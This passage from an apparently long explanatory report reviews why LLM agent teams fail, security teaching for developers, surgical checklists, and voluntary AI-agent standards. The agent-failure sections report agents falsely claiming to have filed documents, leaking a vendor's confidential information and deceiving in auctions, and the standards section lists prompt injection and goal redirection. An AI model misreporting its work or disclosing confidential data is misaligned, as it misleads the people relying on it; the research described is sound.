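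Herlihy made a parallel complaint about blockchains, and like him, these critics belong to the field they want others to read. Wooldridge co-wrote both La Malfa and colleagues' paper and *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025). The latter calls the new wave of agents largely uninformed by earlier experience, and three of its five authors work for Fetch.ai, a company with its own agent platform to promote. A better test of the complaint is whether AI agents fail in ways that the older methods would have prevented.

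### How teams of AI agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, covers more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems. They include ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play the roles of employees in a software company. The researchers worked out their categories from 150 of the runs and had a language model label the rest. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

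- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its instructions or does not know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it.
- **Verification:** the agents finish too early or check their work badly.

In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the information that the username had to be a phone number but did not pass it to the supervising agent, which kept trying the wrong username. La Malfa and colleagues cite an early version of the study, which put 37% of failures in the second group. That group is closest to the older field's speciality, but most failures fell outside it.

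These agents all worked for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that represent different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. It draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios, using recent programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had its own private files and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages.

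Lead agents usually contacted others only if the task said who held the missing documents. One wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent listed in its directory had it. Lead agents also submitted work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

Judging only the final result would have hidden some of these failures. In one dispute, the two sides' agents filed matching agreements to settle for $24,000, and the agreements passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem. The researchers relied partly on automated labelling and make no claim about how common each failure is.

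### Would the older methods have helped?

Neither study repeated its failed runs with a contract net or FIPA's messages, so the answer has to be a judgement.

| Failure in the 2026 tests | Older method | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agent never contacts the agent that holds a document | Announce the task to every agent | Prevents most cases, if software sends the announcement |
| The lead agent submits work before others reply | Set a deadline for replies and require a final report | Prevents most cases, if software enforces it |
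| A price limit disappears when one agent passes a task to another | Give the limit its own field in the message | Preserves the limit, though an agent may still ignore it |
| A buyer's agent reveals its spending policy to the seller | Use sealed bids | Helps only if the agents cannot also chat |
| An agent falsely reports that it has filed a document | Give each message a type | Little, because a false report can have the correct form |

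The last failure exposes a weakness that multi-agent systems researchers already knew about. FIPA defined *inform* partly by what the sender believes, which no other agent can inspect. One of them, Munindar Singh, made this criticism in the 1990s and argued for defining messages by the public commitments they create, which others can check.

Auctions and other formal rules worked better than message formats in the 2026 tests. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents' claims were checked only where the rules required it. In a sealed-bid auction that always awarded the item to the highest authorised bid, deceptive buyers lost to honest ones and the outcome was correct.

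The older field's research on voting may also help when discussion leads agents to give up a correct view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this happening to a minority of agents in a group that estimated probabilities together and criticised each other's answers. Collecting every estimate before the discussion would at least have preserved the minority's view.

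### Why the older systems stayed rare

Few developers had ever seen this research in use, so they had reason to overlook it. Wooldridge and colleagues admit that multi-agent systems never became a common way to write software, and give four reasons. Users could not easily explain their preferences to an agent, including ones a human assistant would take for granted, such as not wanting a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10 on a flight from London to Delhi. Agents also handled ordinary language badly, and computers were too weak for better AI. Finally, the tools came from universities and did not fit the way developers worked, so developers ignored them.

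Language models and faster computers have largely removed the first three obstacles. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that the main bottleneck was the agents, not the network between them. If so, FIPA standardised conversations between agents that were not yet capable enough to justify the effort.

Language models also reduce the need for ontologies. If one airline's system uses the word "origin" and another's uses "departure city", a model can usually tell that they mean the same thing, whereas the designers of older agents had to agree on a term first. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives an example of the ambiguity that remains: two agents can still interpret "New York" differently in a correctly formatted request to book a flight there. One might search all the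 city's airports and the other only JFK.

Strict formats can cause failures too. *MASLab* (2025) tested the multi-agent system AgentVerse with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the failures occurred because the model did not follow the required format. Newer models follow formats much better, so this objection to strict formats is weaker now.

A developer may also not need more than one agent. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared ways of coordinating agents while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. As their title indicates, a sufficiently capable model can do without a team, which would avoid these coordination failures.

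### Agent2Agent and FIPA

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A connects agents to one another, while MCP connects an agent to tools. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, which passes through defined states such as working, completed or failed.

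| | FIPA's standards | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent | A directory where agents register their services | Agent Cards, with no set way to find them |
| Purpose of a message | A type such as *request* or *propose* | Mostly in the text of the message |
| Meaning of terms | A named ontology | Left to the agents |
| Assigning work | Several standard procedures, including the contract net | One agent sends a task to another, without bidding |

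*Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) points out the gap in the first row, that A2A does not specify how agents discover one another's cards. A2A's designers could add some of what is missing. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), version 1.0.1 lets developers define extensions with new operations and sequences of states, which should be enough to build a contract net.

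Anyone who connects services needs a description of each service and a way to track requests, so the two standards' shared general plan does not show that Google's engineers copied it from FIPA. Petrova and colleagues call the simplicity of A2A and MCP a direct response to the older standards' complexity. But engineers who had never heard of FIPA might have made the same choice, because most developers already use lightweight messages over the web.

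A2A itself made little difference to how well agents worked together. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced it with a relay that only passed messages along, results did not change systematically.

The older field's formal methods can still find faults in the new protocols. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) formally modelled the checkout procedure in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. If a customer's agent changes an order and pays before the shop confirms the change, the payment may arrive first and the shop may sell the customer the old order. The standard assumes that the agent waits for each reply, but does not state this. Herlihy found the same kind of concurrency mistake in smart contracts. Christie and colleagues' agents also worked with Google's sample shop, so developers could adopt formal models gradually without replacing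 their existing systems.

### Do the two fields read each other?

None of these works counts how often the two fields cite each other, so the evidence is indirect. Petrova and colleagues found that the two communities publish in separate places. They also found that works on FIPA-ACL or agent communication languages peaked in 2003 at about 44 per 100,000 computer science publications, while works on "agentic AI" reached 807 per 100,000 in the first five months of 2026. A newcomer who reads recent papers is therefore unlikely to come across the older ones by chance.

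La Malfa and colleagues write that agent frameworks from large companies cite only machine-learning research. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite a 1984 book on industrial accidents and a 1991 chapter on human conversation, so they were evidently willing to read old research from other fields, but they cite nothing on KQML, FIPA or the contract net. They do cite a 2024 paper on communication between language models that Wooldridge co-wrote, so some ideas from multi-agent systems research may reach them through newer work.

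A few people now publish in both communities. La Malfa and colleagues presented their complaint at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the developers they criticise were more likely to see it. In May 2026 Wooldridge gave a talk, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, at AAMAS, a conference formed in 2002 from three of the older field's meetings, and asked which lessons from three decades of research still apply. Researchers have also used the older theory to study the new agents. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts what language models said to each other in the game Among Us into Searle's categories, such as assertions, requests and promises.

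## Security teaching and documentation for developers

Developers who never read research papers may still come across an old lesson in a course, a manual or a search result. Better teaching could change what developers know, the code they write in a test, or the security of the software they release. Most experiments measure only code written in a test, and in these experiments people who know about a danger often fail to guard against it.

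### Manuals, books and Stack Overflow

In *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested how the source of information affects Android developers' code. They gave 54 people, mostly students, a half-finished app that tracked how long its user spent in each place. One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books. The fourth could use any website and the same books. Everyone had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, and the instructions barely hinted at security.

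Each task had secure and insecure solutions. In one, the app had to dial a customer support number. A developer could have the app open the phone's dialling screen, which needs no special permission, or place the call itself, which needs one. The first option follows the principle of least privilege. In another, the app had to make an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate, the file that proves its identity, had the wrong name on it. An easy fix is to accept any certificate, but this lets an attacker pose as the server.

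| Source allowed | Working solutions | Of these, secure | Of these, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |

The Stack Overflow group completed 67% of its tasks and the documentation group 40%, but each group produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group's higher completion rate came from 14 more insecure solutions, so the results don't show that developers must choose between working code and secure code. The group given books did well on both, yet only one person in the free-choice group opened a book. The free-choice group spent time on the official documentation, then often copied code from Stack Overflow as the deadline approached.

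Acar and colleagues (2017) found that participants with only books or official documentation could often explain the secure approach but not turn it into working code. They therefore recommended that official documentation include secure examples for the problems developers ask about. The 14 participants who worked as programmers completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

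### Asking for security

A website should store a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. Adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing prevents an attacker from testing one guess against every user at once. The calculation should also be slow, so that each guess takes longer. Functions such as bcrypt add the salt and are slow by design.

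Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied how 20 computer science students stored passwords in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). They extended the study to 40 students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). The students had eight hours to build the registration process for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and told the other half only that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. No one in the second group stored passwords securely, though two tried and gave up.

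Fifteen of the 28 students who submitted insecure code said they would have done better for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) tested this by hiring 43 freelancers through a fake start-up for what looked like an ordinary job. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the task with freelancers who knew it was a study.

| Participants | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
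|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers hired for an apparently real job | 13 of 21 | 4 of 22 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

The results for the two groups of freelancers are so similar that the students' excuse looks weak. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) also reports results for 36 developers employed by companies. These developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but asking for security still made a significant difference.

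Asking developers for security had a large effect, even though the request did not explain how to store a password. This suggests that many developers already knew something about secure storage but did not consider it part of the job. Several freelancers said that the client should have asked for it. But the freelancers' knowledge was often poor. The researchers counted any hashing as secure, and five of the 13 secure solutions from freelancers who had been asked for security used MD5, an outdated and fast hash, without a salt. When the researchers sent a follow-up request to 18 freelancers whose first submissions left passwords unprotected, three responded with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Better teaching could correct that mistake, though one freelancer used Base64 despite knowing that it was the wrong method.

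Half of the students worked with Spring, a framework that includes secure password storage. Among students who attempted security, nearly all those using Spring scored six out of seven for quality, while the others' scores ranged from two to six. But Spring's secure storage was off by default, and no student switched it on without being asked. It therefore helped only those who had already thought of security.

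Advice can also reach developers while they write code. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment with 53 GitHub users, in which some received a security warning from the programming library they were using. Of those who saw the warning, 73% improved their insecure code.

### Copied code in released apps

Evidence about released software is much rarer. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected security-related code snippets from Android discussions on Stack Overflow. They labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, trained a program to label the rest, and searched 1.3 million free Android apps for matching code. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

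These figures depend heavily on a single example, which makes an app accept any certificate. It appeared in about 180,000 of the 196,000 affected apps, while all the other insecure examples together appeared in about 44,000. Correcting that one example might therefore have protected more users than a general course on secure programming.

The study cannot show that Stack Overflow caused all of this. Most of the matching code appeared in questions, not answers, and people often paste their existing code into questions. Some of the code in both the apps and the posts may have come from the same tutorial or library. Microsoft's bulletin counts also cover released software, but they cannot isolate the effect of training.

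### AI assistants as teachers and authors

A developer can now ask an AI assistant to write the code instead of looking for an example. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) reports that when ChatGPT was asked five times to store a password securely, four of the answers used bcrypt. Most of the freelancers did worse. But these requests mentioned security, and a developer who doesn't think to mention it may get a different answer.

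Early experiments on whether AI assistants make people's code less secure gave mixed results. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) summarises another experiment, in which people with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs.

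*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 159 developers. Each had to build a small website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working submissions for five flaws.

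| Flaw | Share without AI | Average share with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 76% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 95% |

Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the trial could have missed a small benefit. The two flaws that became less common occur in code for storing passwords and querying a database, which every submission needed. An assistant can write that code securely without adding anything the developer did not request. Preventing cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request, usually requires an extra protection, and the site appears to work without it. This difference may explain why Gemini helped so unevenly.

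Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Those who reported security experience, which included courses as well as work, scored no better than those who reported none. This is discouraging for security teaching, but the category was too broad to show what a good course could do.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The harder task was to use OAuth to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code for this task, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, although the developers knew the researchers would check security. Only two deliberately brought up security when using Copilot.

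The researchers then reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to make the code more secure. It corrected 13 of the 14 connections that could use outdated encryption, and 42% of those that failed to check the server's name. It neither added nor recommended the missing OAuth protection against stolen authorisation codes. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models, so a newer assistant would probably correct more of these faults when asked.

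Developers who use AI coding assistants still have to ask for security protections or notice when they are missing. In interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that assistants shifted the engineers' thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. Teaching may therefore need to focus less on writing protections and more on noticing when they are missing.

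### What computing degrees require

The main international guidelines for computer science degrees come from two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, and the AI research association AAAI. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), sets a minimal core, which its executive summary describes as what every graduate must know. Its *Body of Knowledge* gives security six core hours, compared with 12 for AI, 32 for algorithms and 55 for mathematics and statistics. A further 35 hours are for students who study security in depth.

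The six hours understate the requirement because other subjects also cover some of the material. Secure coding, for instance, has two core hours in security and six more in subjects such as programming languages and software engineering. Under the guidelines, no student should be able to avoid security, but *The CS2023 Security Challenge*, a 2025 SIGCSE conference session, acknowledged that existing degrees can be hard to change. ABET, which accredits American degrees, has required computer science programmes to cover secure computing since 2019, though universities can spread the material over several courses.

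Few leading American universities require a separate security course. In 2016, Bertram reported in *The Shocking Data Security Gap in Computer Science Education* that none of the top ten computer science programmes required one, and only three of the top 50 did. The latest count is from 2024, when Jack Cable, an adviser at CISA, wrote in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* that 23 of the top 24 still had no such requirement. Cable's online school-by-school list links to Carnegie Mellon's requirements for students who entered in 2017, so some of the underlying information may be old.

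These counts leave out security taught within other courses, and they do not show whether a compulsory course leads to safer software. The 2021 test of smart contract developers does not show this either, because the developers had chosen their own training. A stronger study would compare code written at work by people who graduated before and after their university made security compulsory.

### Courses on building agents

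Many agent developers learn from short online courses, but there seems to be no systematic survey of what these courses teach about permissions, testing or prompt injection. The closest evidence is *The AI Engineering Skills Map In Detail*, a letter by Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI offers courses on agents. Ng lists testing, limiting the damage from failures and considering security early among the fundamentals that AI developers should learn, so at least one prominent teacher is passing on these established lessons of software engineering. The letter does not mention prompt injection or an agent's permissions, but it covers software in general and is not a syllabus.

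A course that taught only ordinary web security would leave the gap David C noticed among experienced web developers. Explaining the attack might not be enough either, if students behaved like the freelancers who stored passwords securely only when a client asked.

Researchers could test this by adapting the password experiment. They could hire developers to build an agent that answers customers' emails, mention security to half of the developers, and compare those who had taken a course with those who had not. They would then check whether each agent could read mail it did not need or send data to a stranger, and whether its developer had tested it with a malicious email. This would measure only code written for a test. To learn about agents in use, the researchers would have to examine agents the same developers later released.

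## Checklists carried from aviation to surgery

Studies of secure programming rarely measure what happens to the people who use the software. Hospitals routinely record deaths and complications, so researchers can check whether a practice borrowed from another field made patients safer. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for surgical teams that drew on aviation. Deaths fell by almost half at the first eight hospitals to test it, but hardly changed when 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists.

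### Two practices from aviation

In October 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed just after take-off because its experienced crew had not released a lock on the controls. Army pilots then wrote short checklists for stages of flight such as take-off and landing. The lists covered steps that every pilot knew but might forget.

Crew training came later and dealt with a different problem, communication between crew members. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was busy with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed him. NASA held a workshop on crew coordination in 1979, and United started a training programme in 1981. This training, now called crew resource management, teaches junior crew members to speak up about dangers and captains to listen.

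Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the WHO project, writes in *The Checklist Manifesto* that his first draft proved too long and unclear in the operating room. He then visited Boeing, where a checklist designer, Daniel Boorman, advised him to keep the lists short and tie each one to a definite pause in the work. The WHO's version has 19 items and three pauses.

| Pause | When | Examples of items |
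|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | The patient has confirmed their identity and the operation; the team knows of any allergies |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone gives their name and role; the surgeon describes the critical steps; the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges; the team discusses the patient's recovery |

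Like crew training, the checklist's introductions and discussions are meant to make it easier to speak up. But a hospital can adopt the checklist without giving anyone that training.

### The first eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a district hospital in Tanzania to large city hospitals in London, Seattle and Toronto. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

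The hospitals received help in introducing the checklist. At each one, a local investigator led the project with the support of the hospital's managers. After the first phase, the researchers told each investigator where the hospital's care was weak. They also visited every site and supplied a training video.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the improvements had more than one cause. At one hospital in a lower-income country, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That one previously neglected step probably accounts for much of the improvement there. At a hospital in a high-income country, 94% of patients were already receiving all six safety steps that the researchers measured. This share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication during team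 discussions, which the researchers could not measure, could explain the fall, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that a gradual improvement in surgery was unlikely to produce such a large change in less than a year. They also found that the results held whether or not a researcher was in the room. Staff could still have taken more care because they knew somebody was counting complications.

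### Ontario

From July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and in three months afterwards. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) reports that deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and that neither change was statistically significant. Nearly all the hospitals reported using the checklist in over 90% of operations.

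Allowing for chance, Urbach's data are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. The checklist may still have had an effect, but the data rule out a fall as large as the one at the first eight hospitals.

### A randomised trial in Norway

In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. This let them compare each specialty with its own earlier results while others had yet to start, and made it easier to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time.

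Complications followed 19.9% of operations before the checklist and 12.4% afterwards. In operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist, the rate was 11.5%. The 12.4% figure is the fairer comparison, because teams may skip parts of a checklist in the most difficult cases. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been due to chance.

The trial is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but it has weaknesses. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a completed checklist, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. The benefit remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness and other differences, but the adjusted analysis left out operations with incomplete checklists. Their figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in those operations,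 well below the original 19.9%, so either a partly completed checklist helps or something else was improving too.

### Training whole teams

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, began with a training programme that adapted crew resource management to surgery. James Bagian, a doctor and former astronaut who helped to develop the programme, had been stunned by how casually hospital staff communicated, according to *Training OR Staff in Teamwork Markedly Reduces Mortality Rates* in Becker's Hospital Review.

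In the programme that Neily, Mills and colleagues describe in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, each hospital prepared for two months and then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold a discussion before and after each operation, using a checklist that the hospital had adapted to its needs. Trainers then held quarterly coaching calls for a year. Some teams reported that the discussions had revealed missing equipment or a patient taking blood thinners.

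Deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at 34 that had not. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with an unusually bad year often improve the next year by chance, so the difference between 18% and 7% probably exaggerates the benefit. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting rates and other characteristics, deaths still fell about 50% more in the trained group.

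Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. One possible explanation is that teams needed time to change their habits. Another is that the earliest hospitals were more likely to improve anyway, because regional managers chose training dates partly according to how ready their hospitals were.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
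|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| Neily and colleagues, trained hospitals | 1.7% | 1.4% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Neily and colleagues, untrained hospitals | 1.5% | 1.4% | Not compared | Not compared |

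The complication rates are not comparable between studies, because each study defined and recorded complications differently.

### Reported use and actual use

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a leading patient-safety researcher, argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams had not really used it. Urbach's team had no observers in the operating rooms, so nobody can confirm this directly, but later research shows that hospital records of checklist use can be badly wrong.

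*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records.

| Part of the checklist | Items completed, according to records | Items completed, on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

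All 45 teams did some form of sign-in and time-out, so a hospital that checked only whether these pauses happened would have reported full compliance. But half of the time-outs lasted less than about 42 seconds, and on average about a quarter of the people in the room were doing something else during the pauses. The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked the items.

The video figures may understate safety because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so a nurse's silent equipment check would not have counted. But the staff had agreed to the recording and may have been more careful than usual. The study covers a single operating room, but the pattern is common. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of operations, but the share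 they completed varied widely.

Poor use of the checklist is therefore a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but supporters of any checklist can blame a disappointing result on the people who used it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how teams use the checklist before they know how the patients fared.

### Other explanations for Ontario

Ontario's patients were at lower risk, which left fewer deaths to prevent, but that cannot fully explain the result. At the four pilot hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%. A similar fall in Ontario would have reduced the rate from 0.71% to about 0.47%, and a study of 200,000 operations would easily have detected it.

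But the fall in deaths at those four hospitals was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore conflict less over deaths in rich countries than their headline results suggest, and both are compatible with a modest benefit. The conflict over complications is harder to resolve, because complications at the same four hospitals fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Part of the difference may be because Haynes and colleagues trained people to look for complications, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which miss many of them.

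Three months may have been too short for Ontario's teams to change how they worked. The VHA's results fit this explanation, but those from the first eight hospitals do not. Haynes and colleagues began collecting data there in the first week of using the checklist and still found a large improvement, though those hospitals had a local leader and outside help from the start.

Finally, the early results may have been too optimistic. The eight hospitals had committed themselves to the project, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from other improvements made at the same time. Ontario's study had the same design but covered far more hospitals, including those that adopted a checklist mainly because the province expected it. The Norwegian trial makes it unlikely that bias explains all of the benefit, at least for complications.

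### What the reviews add

Later reviews differ on how much the checklist helps. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group from the same period. A more favourable review, *Impact of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist relative to its design*, concluded that the checklist improves patients' outcomes and teamwork, though staff often felt it slowed them down.

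*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies. Only 38% of them gave any description of how teams carried out the checklist, so most of the research cannot show whether a disappointing result came from the checklist or from the way a hospital used it. Among the studies that did describe this, the checklist was more clearly linked to better communication and safety culture than to fewer deaths or complications.

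Scotland provides some of the better evidence for a national checklist programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery there. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely cause. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and other measures in it may have contributed.

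Rapid adoption made better evidence harder to obtain. The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that four countries already had national programmes when Haynes and colleagues published their results, and quoted Gawande urging others not to waste time. Hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to adopt the checklist, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. That is extremely fast by medicine's standards. Haugen and colleagues point out that once a country had adopted the checklist nationally, researchers there could no longer run a trial with a group that did not use it.

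### What hospitals copied

A checklist is easy to copy because it fits on one page. Crew training takes much longer and works only if people with authority support it. A nurse who stops an operation to ask about antibiotics needs to know that the surgeon will answer and that the hospital will back her if he objects. The VHA could close operating rooms for a day and require surgeons to attend the training. An order to report completed checklists does not give a nurse the same support.

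*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that the average completeness of checklist forms at a Croatian hospital rose from 78% to 86% after the director sent a letter stressing that the checklist was mandatory, and to 95% after meetings and an audit. The researchers examined the forms and not the operations, so the increase could reflect better surgical practice or only more boxes being ticked.

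*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a more demanding approach in South Carolina, a voluntary twelve-part programme designed to change how surgical teams behaved as well as to introduce the checklist. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaths fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, but did not fall significantly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme may be better managed in other ways, so this result also does not prove that the programme reduced deaths.

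None of these studies randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist with or without team training, so they cannot show how much the training adds. The Norwegian results suggest that a hospital can benefit without a deep change in culture. Complications fell there, although a parallel study by the same team did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected. The staff had, however, received lectures and other instruction on using the checklist.

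The evidence suggests that a hospital may not get the same results as the pilot hospitals if it copies the checklist without the preparation, local leadership and support they had. It also cannot tell from completed forms whether its teams have changed how they work.

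## Standards, rules and liability for AI agents

Standards can introduce developers to established engineering lessons, and laws can push them to apply lessons they know but have not acted on. Several organisations published standards or guidance for AI agents between 2023 and 2026, nearly all of it voluntary. Two European Union laws also cover some agents, though not all of the duties in these laws apply yet. Older rules on payment cards and household devices give some idea of what such measures can achieve.

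### What the voluntary guidance asks for

OWASP's original Top 10 gave web developers a common name for injection. In 2023, OWASP published a list for language-model applications. The 2025 edition of that list ranks prompt injection first and also warns of "excessive agency", giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires. OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, with help from more than 100 contributors. Its first three entries are attackers' redirection of an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and permissions. Others cover problems that were rare in web applications, such as corrupted memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. The launch announcement from OWASP (2025) quotes praise from security companies, which is weak evidence that developers use the list.

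ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more detailed. ETSI, a European body best known for telecommunications standards, published a first version called TS 104 223 in April 2025 and turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles and 72 separate items in the first version. Among other things, organisations that follow the standard must:

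- give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of granting them;
- train developers in secure coding for AI;
- test every system for security before release;
- log what the system and its users do;
- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities;
- write and test a plan for handling incidents.

The standard only recommends independent testers, human oversight and the ability to restore a known good state. Even its firm requirements leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Replit could have argued that it met the rule on permissions, since its agent needed to change the database and there was only one. Another provision requires developers to design systems that withstand attacks on AI, but nobody can guarantee that a system will withstand prompt injection. The standard partly allows for this by requiring developers who cannot remove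 a threat to tell the organisation that runs the system, which must then tell its users.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard, but adoption does not make it law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. A company can therefore ignore the standard unless a customer writes it into a contract.

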